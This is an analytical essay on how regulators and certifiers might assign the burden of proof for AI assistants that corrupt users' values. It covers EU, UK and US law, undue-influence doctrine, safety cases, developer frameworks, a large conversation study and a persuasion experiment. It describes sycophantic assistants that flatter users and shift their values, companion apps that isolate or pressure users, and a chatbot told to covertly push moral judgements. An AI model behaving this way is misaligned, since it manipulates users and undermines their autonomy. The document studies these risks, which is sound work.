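The new directive has the same limit. A court may presume a defect or a causal link but not damage, and Article 6 contains a closed list of what counts as damage. The list covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health," as well as harm to property and the destruction or corruption of data. The presumptions could therefore help the woman if months of conversation left her with clinical depression. If the conversations instead left her content with a new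 view of her duties, the presumptions would not help her or her brother, because she would have no damage to claim for.

British law has a similar gap. *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms*, published by Tech Policy Press, tests existing law on four invented scenarios and finds poor coverage in all of them. In one, a companion chatbot gradually reinforces a user's political views until he becomes more intolerant. Even this scenario is easier to judge than the case of the ageing parents, because most readers will agree that growing more intolerant is bad.

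### Is an unequal result the harm, or only a sign of it?

In American employment law, the burden of proof in disparate impact cases traditionally moves back and forth between worker and employer. The worker first shows that a specific policy, such as an aptitude test, causes a significant statistical disparity between groups. The employer then has to show that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. If it does, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. This last step would be useful for AI, because an objector could concede that an assistant helps people and still win by showing that a version that flatters them less would help them just as much.

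This approach is now losing political support. In June 2026, the Justice Department announced that its lawyers considered the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the lawyers want to presume that workplace requirements are job-related and make workers prove that an equally effective alternative exists. The agency responsible for the guidelines has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them, according to *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (Law360). In July, the Education Department abandoned its own version for schools, according to *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (ABC News, 2026). However, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that the Justice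 Department's opinion does not change the underlying statute or stop workers from suing.

Much of this dispute is about what should count as discrimination. Some people think a policy that needlessly shuts out one group is wrong whatever the employer intended. The Justice Department's lawyers think the law should only reach practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, so they treat a disparity only as evidence of intent. The three steps let judges decide cases for decades without resolving this disagreement, and a new government has reopened it. A presumption about value corruption would probably be at least as fragile.

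### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. If it fails, it doesn't have to withdraw the model, but it takes on extra duties, such as testing the model and reducing the risks. A certifier could similarly let weak warning signs trigger a duty to investigate and require stronger evidence before refusing approval.

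The other presumption favours developers. If a company follows an official European technical standard, regulators presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This saves time when engineers agree on what a good product looks like. A standard on value corruption would first need an agreed definition, and a company that met a bad standard would still gain the presumption.

The Act's ban on manipulation, which has applied since February 2025, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must substantially impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban contains no presumption, so a regulator has to show all of this. That would be difficult with the assistant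 in the example, which used no obvious technique and caused no harm that everyone would recognise.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, thinks the ban will miss much of what chatbots do. It can cover harm that builds up over time, but he argues that it is unlikely to prevent harm from months of seemingly insignificant conversations. He also doubts that labels will help, because some research suggests that telling people they are talking to an AI makes them trust it more. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* similarly finds that the Act is poorly suited to harms from long relationships, and calls for a dedicated theory of harm. Such a theory would supply the criterion for harm if people could agree on it.

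### Rules about how companions behave

American states have mostly avoided the question. *AI Companion Legislation in the United States* (Irvin, Bhargava and Knox, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on chatbots by July 2026. Connecticut's law, one of the most detailed, requires companies to take measures to stop AI companions from using manipulative techniques to keep users under 18 talking. These techniques include excessive praise, pretending to be upset when the user wants to leave, isolating the user from family or friends, encouraging secrecy towards parents, and asking for purchases or gifts to keep the relationship going.

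Many of these would be warning signs in an undue influence case. But Connecticut requires the company to prevent the conduct itself, so no one has to infer anything from it about the user's mind, which makes the rule much easier to enforce. Researchers can count such conduct, and the AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026) reports 276 dark patterns, or manipulative design tricks, in five popular companion apps. Laws like this may still face free-speech challenges, and they do nothing about an honest assistant that never flatters its users but still changes what they value.

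### The ageing parents again

Suppose the certifier adopts a version of the undue influence test. The certifier would then presume that an assistant corrupts its users' values if users trust the assistant with personal matters and something about its influence calls for explanation.

The first condition is easy to meet, since the woman talked to the assistant about her family most evenings for six months. The second is less clear. Her change of mind is not strange in itself, because plenty of people decide that they can't take in a parent. A certifier would have to look for something odd in how the change came about:

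| Possible warning sign | Present in this case? | What could rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| Users' views shift more than those of similar people who don't use the assistant | Unclear, because heavy users also live further from their parents | A randomised trial that convincingly shows no such effect |
| The assistant agrees with whatever the user said last | Yes, it tended to | Logs showing that it regularly raised the other side |
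| The assistant steers users away from family and other advisers | No evidence of it | Logs showing that it suggested talking to them |
| The developer withholds its records | Not so far | Handing them over |

If one sign is enough, the assistant's tendency to agree triggers the presumption. The developer could respond with an experiment, randomly giving half of its new users a version that also presents the case for taking in a parent, roughly as an independent adviser would. If only the users of the agreeable version loosen their views, the developer has failed to rebut the presumption but has found a remedy, since it can release the other version instead. The best argument for the compromise is that nobody has to decide what daughters owe their fathers to run this test and act on the result.

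The experiment could also show that both groups loosen their views equally, and far more than people who have no assistant. The developer would then have shown that agreeableness was not to blame. That is a good answer if the certifier presumed manipulation, but no log or trial could rebut a presumption that users' values got worse. So the compromise works properly only when the certifier presumes something that evidence could disprove.

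### Gaming the signs

People who know which signs arouse suspicion can avoid them. For example, a large gift to a new acquaintance calls for explanation, but one to a spouse usually does not. In four of Horton and Weisbord's cases, the claimants alleged that someone had used undue influence on an owner after a sham marriage. Two of the weddings took place in secret, and another less than a week before the owner died. Jotwell remarks that such weddings can arouse suspicion instead of allaying it, so trying to avoid the known signs sometimes fails. It is more likely to fail when a judge can consider all the circumstances than when a certifier has a fixed checklist.

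A party can also game its rebuttal. In *Etridge*, Lord Bingham wanted banks to have clear and simple minimum requirements for making sure a wife understood what she was signing, but he admitted that meeting them would not eliminate the risk that her husband had coerced her. Similarly, a developer could add a message every evening that suggests talking to a relative, and its logs would look excellent even if nearly every user dismissed the message without reading it.

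Gaming can make a warning sign useless, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 percent of assistants corrupt their users' values, and a warning sign appears in 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 assistants, 80 corrupting ones and 180 innocent ones would show the sign, so an assistant that showed it would have about a 31 percent chance of being corrupting. The presumption would be wrong more often than right, which is tolerable only if innocent developers can rebut it easily. Now suppose developers learn to hide the sign, so that it appears in only 20 percent of the corrupting assistants too. The chance falls to 10 percent, the same as the certifier would have estimated without checking for the sign.

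### Who decides what looks suspicious?

In practice, nobody could work out those percentages without first knowing which assistants corrupt their users, which people disagree about. A certifier could calibrate its signs on cases that nearly everyone condemns, such as assistants that lie to frightened users, and then apply them to the rest. Judges have done roughly this with undue influence. But signs that reliably identify lying assistants may be of little help in judging honest ones.

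The warning signs can also depend on a view of what is good for people. If isolation from family is one of the signs, an assistant shows it by urging a woman to keep away from a violent partner, and the developer would have to reply that this isolation was good for her. Most people would accept that reply, but they would be less likely to agree about a user who stopped seeing his parents because of their politics or religion.

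The test of what calls for explanation raises the same problem, because judges compare a transaction with the ordinary motives of ordinary people. Victorian society was deeply suspicious of religious sisterhoods when Allcard sued. More recently, some scholars have suspected courts of using undue influence to punish gifts that judges find unnatural, such as gifts to same-sex partners. Horton and Weisbord found that relatives did no better than other claimants. This is reassuring, but they had few outcomes to compare.

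An AI certifier could easily pick up a similar bias. The woman's brother noticed her change of mind because it went against what their family expected. If the assistant had agreed just as readily while she talked herself into giving up her job to nurse her father, he might have thought she had grown up. A certifier could try to be even-handed by treating a large shift in either direction as a warning sign, but then it would also have to suspect any assistant that was good at helping people think.

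## The view that developers must defend the criterion as well as the evidence

A certifier who chooses warning signs has to decide, often without saying so, which influences are bad for people. Under the fourth view, the developer makes that decision instead. To get a certificate, it must say what it means by harm, defend that definition against the alternatives, and then show evidence that its system does not cause harm in that sense. The certifier can refuse the certificate if either the definition or the evidence is inadequate.

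Developers must do more under this view than show safety first. In the hypothetical trial of 10,000 users, the regulator had to pick a criterion before it could use even perfect evidence, whereas here the developer has to pick one and argue for it. The certifier would refuse the assistant in the ageing-parents example because its developer hasn't said what corrupting someone's values would mean. But the developer could come back with an argument, and engineers in other industries have long written such arguments.

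### What goes into a safety case

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the first safety cases to the British nuclear industry's response, in 1965, to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale in north-west England. Regulators began to set goals and expect operators to show how they would meet them, rather than prescribing methods, because operators knew their own plants best and detailed rules could soon fall out of date. Offshore oil companies began writing safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the owners of high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

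Engineers often draw the argument in a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The main claim goes at the top. Narrower claims that support it go below, with boxes explaining the reasoning, and references to test results and other evidence go at the bottom.

Habli and colleagues describe an AI system on a satellite that looks for wildfires and alerts the emergency services. Its case might include these parts (the defeater is an added illustration):

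| Part | In the wildfire case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The alert system is acceptably safe |
| Context | It watches a particular region, and firefighters act on its alerts |
| Argument | The main hazards are missed fires and false alarms, and the system keeps both rare enough |
| Evidence | In tests, it finds 95 percent of the active fires in the satellite's images |
| Defeater | Fires in this region look different from those in the test images |

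The test results don't show why 95 percent is enough, so someone still has to explain that. Habli and colleagues would have the developer justify its safety requirements in a confidence argument, a separate argument for trusting a particular step of the case. One way to justify a requirement is to base it on an existing system, as they do when they allow the new system no more false alarms than the existing fire-alert service, which averages 52 a month. So even though everyone agrees that missing a fire is bad, the developer has to argue for its interpretation of "acceptably safe" as well as for the claim that the system meets it.

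Reviewers also need a way to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves. If they estimate the probability of each step, a case with ten independent steps, each 95 percent likely to hold, has only about a 60 percent chance of holding in full, and few people would trust the individual estimates to that precision. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed listing the defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, and counting how many the developer has eliminated. A case deserves more confidence after the developer has eliminated eight of its ten known defeaters than after only three. However, the count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one and leaves out doubts that nobody thought of.

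### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law generally requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed by a rockfall, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The employer may leave the risk in place only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

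Suppose a barrier costs £150,000 and would prevent harm worth £100,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but under ALARP the company would probably have to build it, because the cost is not out of all proportion to the benefit. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer accused of breaking such a duty bears the burden of proving that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

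Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, recommend ALARP for advanced AI, which means keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable". They note that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human life, the harm might count as infinite, and they think ALARP eases this problem. It's hard to see how, since ALARP lets developers stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the harm avoided, and no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm.

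The principle works better for the ageing-parents assistant. If a version that also presents the case for taking in a parent costs little more and users like it nearly as much, the developer should release that version, even if the evidence that the agreeable version does harm is weak. But ALARP depends on agreement about what would lower the risk. An assistant that discouraged its users from changing their minds would be safer on the earlier-self account but more dangerous to anyone who starts out with cruel or mistaken values.

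### From safety to ethics

In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) extend the method to properties such as fairness and respect for autonomy. They answer the common complaint that ethical principles are too vague for engineers by treating principles as starting points. Respecting autonomy requires different things of a chatbot that teaches children and one that helps to assess people with mental health disorders. The developer has to work out what the principle requires with the people its product affects, and write down the reasons. Later objections can overturn the resulting argument, which Burr and Leslie see as an opportunity for more people to take part.

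In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) offer a reusable template called PRAISE. It rests on four principles from medical ethics: justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not causing unjustified harm) and respect for human autonomy. A fifth, transparency, supports the others. The template also states its criterion, which is that a system is ethically acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy it. The criterion counts only reasonable objections because anyone can object to anything.

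They illustrate the template with an imagined fleet of driverless taxis in a city centre. The developer first lists who benefits and how, such as passengers who get cheaper journeys and residents who get cleaner air. It then lists who might suffer harm, including pedestrians a car might hit or film, and taxi drivers who might lose their jobs. It also lists constraints on people's autonomy. For example, a lone passenger at night might not want the car to stop for a drunken stag party.

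The developer then compares the lists. No group may bear only risks, so the taxi drivers must get something in return, such as retraining. The service must not entrench existing inequalities either, as it might if disabled passengers couldn't use it. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups go back and forth between general principles, practical facts and their judgements about particular points until they reach an arrangement they can all endorse. Porter and colleagues take this procedure, called reflective equilibrium, from the philosopher John Rawls.

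Applying the template to the ageing-parents assistant means considering the woman's father, whom the four accounts of corruption mostly leave out. He may lose a home with his daughter and gets no obvious benefit from her conversations with the assistant. If parents like him bear only risks, the developer has to change something or compensate them. The developer could reply that a daughter's decision about her own home isn't a risk the assistant imposes on her father, but would have to make that argument openly.

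PRAISE includes a separate argument for its own principles, as the fourth view requires. Porter and colleagues claim only that the principles are a credible basis for judging a system, and accept that others might work. They also reply to Luke Munn, who calls ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated from engineers' work and toothless. They say their template defines its terms and has a place for arguing about trade-offs, and that regulators increasingly draw on ethical frameworks when deciding what to approve. These answers are fair, but Porter and colleagues leave open what makes a constraint on autonomy "undue", and much of the disagreement about value corruption is about that question.

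The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument puts PRAISE at the top of a larger safety case, above an argument about the whole system and its setting, and arguments about the AI models inside it. This structure is useful because it forces a developer to connect a test score to something people care about. Habli and colleagues admit that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements.

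### A case for the assistant

Suppose the developer of the ageing-parents assistant wants to claim that it does not corrupt its users' values over six months of ordinary conversation with adults. The developer proposes that the assistant corrupts a user's values if it changes them and she would disown the change after learning how it happened and hearing the best case for her old view. The developer also proposes that this may happen to no more than 1 user in 1,000.

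The developer can defend this criterion on several grounds. It leaves the judgement to the person whose values are at stake, so the company doesn't have to decide what daughters owe their fathers. It counts against an assistant that lies to a frightened woman about her father's health. It doesn't class good teachers as harmful, as the earlier-self test would. And because users hear the case for their old view, they are less likely to endorse the new one out of habit. The developer also needs to defend the limit of 1 in 1,000. As in the wildfire case, it could compare the limit with a rate people already accept, such as how many people regret a change of heart after six months with a human counsellor, if anyone has measured that.

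For evidence, the developer runs a randomised trial that measures people's values before and after. Some weeks after the users stop, independent interviewers show them what the assistant said and make the best case they can for the users' old view. Other reviewers read a random sample of conversations, looking for deception and pressure. Suppose 4 of 10,000 users disown the change, as in the earlier invented trial. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

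The developer then has to list the defeaters:

| Defeater | The developer's answer | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Months of agreement have dulled users' judgement, so they would endorse anything | Users of a version that argues back endorse their changes just as often | Both versions may dull judgement |
| Users who regretted the change avoided the interview | Interviewers traced most of those who dropped out | The rest may be the unhappiest |
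| The company will update the assistant | It will repeat the trial after each major update | Small updates may add up |
| A reasonable rival criterion gives a different verdict | No further trial can answer this | Whether the developer chose the right criterion |

Only the last defeater is serious. By the earlier-self criterion, the same assistant corrupted 600 of the 10,000 users, and the limit is 10. By a criterion that counts agreeing with people regardless of their reasons as corruption, it corrupted 700. Serious philosophers hold views close to each of these, and the woman's brother holds a third view.

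If the certifier requires developers to show that their criterion is better than every reasonable rival, good influences will fail along with bad ones, as they could under safety first. But if it accepts any respectable criterion, companies will choose whichever one their product already meets, usually some version of the later-self test.

An intermediate rule seems more workable. The developer would report the result under each serious rival criterion and explain why that result should not decide the matter. It would also make any change that improved the result under a rival criterion without much expense or trouble, much as ALARP requires. In this case, it would release the version that presents the other side and tell new users how earlier users' views had shifted, so that anyone who would object could decline. These steps might greatly reduce the 700, but they probably wouldn't bring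 the 600 close to 10. The certifier would still have to judge whether the developer had defended its criterion well enough.

The developer could also make a narrower claim, that very few users disown the changes. Its trial supports that claim, but not the claim that the assistant corrupts nobody's values. The brother could accept the narrower claim and still reject the broader one, and a certificate limited to the narrower claim would be accurate.

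### What developers do about manipulation now

Developers' published frameworks cover much less than this. The closest thing to an official requirement to defend a criterion is in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign to justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Before releasing a model, they must also explain why its risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail, which are effectively defeaters.

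The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each risk, based at least partly on what a model can do. But the Code limits harmful manipulation to "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, aimed either at the public on a large scale or at people who make especially important decisions. An assistant that agrees with millions of people about their parents may fall outside this definition because, despite its reach, its agreement is not obviously strategic.

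Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to a degree that would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory. It also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, so the level doesn't clearly cover an assistant that changes its users' values without anyone intending it.

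Google requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches a critical level. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google considers its risk acceptable. The default therefore favours release, and the definition of the level determines whether anyone has to write a safety case.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes a method developers could use to collect some of the evidence. Researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a condition without AI or to a model with or without explicit steering. They then measure attitudes again and observe what people do, to learn how often the model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. A method like this could supply much of the factual evidence for the assistant's case, though people would have to use the assistant for months.

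OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its main categories of risk. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the tracked categories to three and left persuasion out. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through measures including its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the new framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

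OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, including those of the EU's Code, covers manipulation again. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. The document is a public summary, so the version regulators receive may contain more. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on who is using the model and why, but less convincing for value corruption, because the people who monitor conversations still need to know what to look for.

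### Acting on a danger that nobody has shown

In some other areas, developers have let doubt count against them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, because it worried that the model might significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, as it had for earlier models. It therefore imposed conditions on its own release, tightening security against theft of the model and adding filters to block dangerous answers.

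Anthropic adopted another default in November 2026. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

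OpenAI has similarly sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

These decisions put the burden of persuasion on the developer, at least within its own procedures. But each relied on a threshold the company had already written. Because Anthropic had described the kind of help with weapons it was worried about, it could ask whether it had ruled that help out. A developer that hasn't defined value corruption can't ask the same question about it, so its doubts will never trigger a safeguard.

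The wording of the threshold can matter as much as the evidence. If Anthropic's policy had counted only observed speed-ups, the company could not have given the same reason for its November finding. Similarly, a threshold for value corruption could be worded so that a developer acts only after users' values have changed, or when it expects the next model to change them.

### Criticisms of safety cases

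Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI researchers have adopted the name without much of the practice. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and revise it until the system goes out of use. Most proposals for AI have developers write it once the model exists, arguing that the model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Reporting that a test plane had not crashed would be a poor substitute for explaining those decisions.

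The objection is strong in the case of value corruption. An assistant that agrees with everyone probably does so because its training rewarded answers that people liked. A developer that first thinks about this in the week before release can do little except add a warning. Developers may reply that newer rules already deal with the problem. The EU's Code, for instance, requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, but this will help only if they treat changes in users' values as a risk.

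Feakins and colleagues also criticise diagrams that connect a claim to evidence with no argument in between. The missing argument would often have contained the criterion. Suppose a company supports the claim that its assistant doesn't corrupt anyone with a survey in which 98 percent of users say they are happy. A reviewer who asks why happiness shows that nobody was corrupted will find that the company has assumed the later-self test without defending it.

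Even a careful case can pass over a disputed harm. In a simplified example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer trains a model on human ratings to reduce dangerous answers about weapons. This training can make the model more sycophantic, and the "risk owner" may decide to accept that. The trade-off may well be sensible, but in the ageing-parents example, sycophancy is the alleged corruption, and the risk owner would be the company, not the woman or her father. Feakins and colleagues say elsewhere that users and regulators should help decide which remaining risks to tolerate.

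A different criticism is that a safety case encourages the people writing it to confirm what they already believe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries about bad effects on developers' thinking and would prefer them to focus on gathering evidence. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", and an official review found an example of it after a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in 2006.

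Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence, particularly about risks, from the beginning of development. Listing defeaters should also help if its authors look for them honestly, but that is a lot to ask of a company with a product to sell. Joshua Clymer and colleagues have suggested that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Still, an opposing case seems more useful when the criterion is in dispute. The developer's staff may find flaws in their own trial, but they are unlikely to argue as well as the woman's brother would that people have a duty to take in their parents.

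Outsiders can't criticise a case they haven't seen, and many products are built on another company's model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that leading developers don't give their customers safety cases for the models they supply. A small company that builds a companion app on such a model would have to defend the app's effect on users without knowing how the supplier trained the model to please them.

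There is also little solid evidence that safety cases improve safety. Habli and colleagues, who advocate them, concede that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible. Defenders can point to decades of use in dangerous industries, where an accident will sometimes expose a bad argument. A bad argument about value corruption could go unnoticed much longer, because users whose values had been corrupted might be happy with the result.

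## Can anyone produce the evidence

When neither side can meet the burden of proof, the choice of who bears it decides the case in advance, as in the ageing-parents example. A certifier therefore needs to know what evidence each side could produce today.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma." AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. If governments act early, they may get stuck with rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some evidence of value corruption is now available, and the most extensive comes from a developer.

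### One and a half million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could leave someone less able to run their own life. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort her view of reality by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort her value judgement by pressing her to rank jobs above wildlife when wildlife matters more to her. Or it could distort her actions by drafting a public comment that doesn't express what she thinks. Of the three, distorting her value judgement is the closest to value corruption.

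Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person's own values are, so they usually can't tell whether the assistant moved the person away from them. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the potential for distortion. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about her illness. This creates the potential to override the patient's wishes, but whether that happens depends on what the doctor does and what the patient wants.

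The analysis used Claude models to protect users' privacy. A small model first discarded obviously irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and kept about 110,000. A larger model then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

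| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Action | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

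These rates are low, but in a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

To test the larger model, a person rated 50 conversations from a separate set with user feedback. The seven rating scales covered the three distortions and four conditions that might make them worse, such as the user being in distress. The larger model chose the same level as the person 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. The agreement is decent, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe, so a certifier can't put much trust in the exact rates. In another check, on 5,000 conversations with user feedback, the small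 model discarded about 12 percent of those that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe for distortion.

A bigger problem for the ageing-parents example is that the instructions tell the rating model not to count cases where a user expresses her own judgement and the assistant merely validates it. The woman's assistant did roughly this when it agreed with whatever she had said last. The model might therefore have rated her conversations "none," although half the people who read them think the assistant flattered her out of an obligation.

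### Users liked the conversations that worried the researchers

Anthropic has a separate set of conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In this set, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held for all three kinds of distortion and across subjects.

A developer can't use high ratings to show that its assistant is harmless. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had been distorted, but those signs often included regret, so low ratings were to be expected.

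The ratings don't prove the objectors' case either. Someone may give a thumbs up because the assistant helped her through a bad evening, and nobody knows how she would have rated a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may sometimes want to defer to an assistant.

They also checked whether training would encourage these conversations. Developers often train an assistant with a preference model, which scores possible answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement, and used a preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Picking the highest-scoring answers made the assistant neither much more nor much less likely to take over. This is mildly reassuring about that preference model, but it also means that its scores did little to correct the problem.

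The rated conversations show a rise in worrying cases between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models could be the cause, since the sharpest increase came around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations. Without an experiment, even the developer may be unable to tell from its own data what caused a change.

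### What zero detections prove

The search of 1.5 million conversations found no case of actual value distortion. A developer would naturally want to lead its safety case with this result. Whether it should do so depends on how many cases the search would have caught.

Suppose that it would have caught all of them. If a fraction p of all conversations involve actual value distortion, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains none is

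(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5 percent. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1.5 million conversations, the upper bound is 2 cases per million. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have at most 200 cases daily.

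Now suppose that the search catches only a fraction d of the cases. The upper bound becomes 3/(n × d), so it grows as the search gets worse:

| Share of cases the search catches | Upper bound per million conversations | Upper bound per day, with 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 200 |
| One in ten | 20 | 2,000 |
| One in a hundred | 200 | 20,000 |
| Unknown | No bound | No bound |

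The last row describes the actual study. For false beliefs and regretted actions, Sharma and colleagues found a handful of genuine examples and adjusted their instructions until the model recognised them. They looked for examples of actual value distortion too, but found none to test the model on. (The ratings data do include an approval rate for conversations that the model put in this category, so it can evidently flag something. That still doesn't reveal how many cases it misses.)

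The study probably missed many cases, because it could only find one if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who regrets a change of heart three months later will probably tell a friend, or nobody. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow a view that shifted a little every week. It would almost certainly not detect the case of the woman in the example, who changed her mind over six months and is happy about it.

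The unknown detection rate could easily change a certifier's decision. Suppose a rule allows an assistant to corrupt the values of no more than 1 user in 1,000. Suppose also that a typical user has 150 conversations in six months, each with the same small risk. If the search catches every case, the upper bound is about 0.3 users in 1,000, and the assistant passes. If it catches one case in ten, the bound is about 3 in 1,000, and the developer has failed to show that the assistant meets the limit.

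Someone could estimate the detection rate by collecting known cases and running the search on them. If interviewers found 100 people whose values an assistant had corrupted, and the search flagged 10 of them, the rate would be about 10 percent. But the interviewers would first need a criterion for deciding whose values had been corrupted. A search for regret already relies on something like the later-self test, and a search based on the earlier-self test would need a different set of known cases.

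Sharma and colleagues warn that finding no value distortion is not evidence that there was none. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing and safeguards, OpenAI similarly warned that a lack of observed failures in its tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Unlike a search of conversations, an experiment can show cause and effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (April 2026) describes an experiment with 53 young people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. They read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral the behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 9. After rating each scenario, they spoke to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again.

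In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. The researchers instructed it to persuade through questions and comparisons and never to reveal which way it was pushing. In the other four rounds, a control chatbot discussed something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the scenarios again.

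| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Control rounds, same 47 people | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The strictness group is smaller because some participants never gave a rating low enough to be included. Participants' views on how much punishment people deserved changed much less. The chatbot had a modest overall effect on those ratings at first, but the effect was gone two weeks later.

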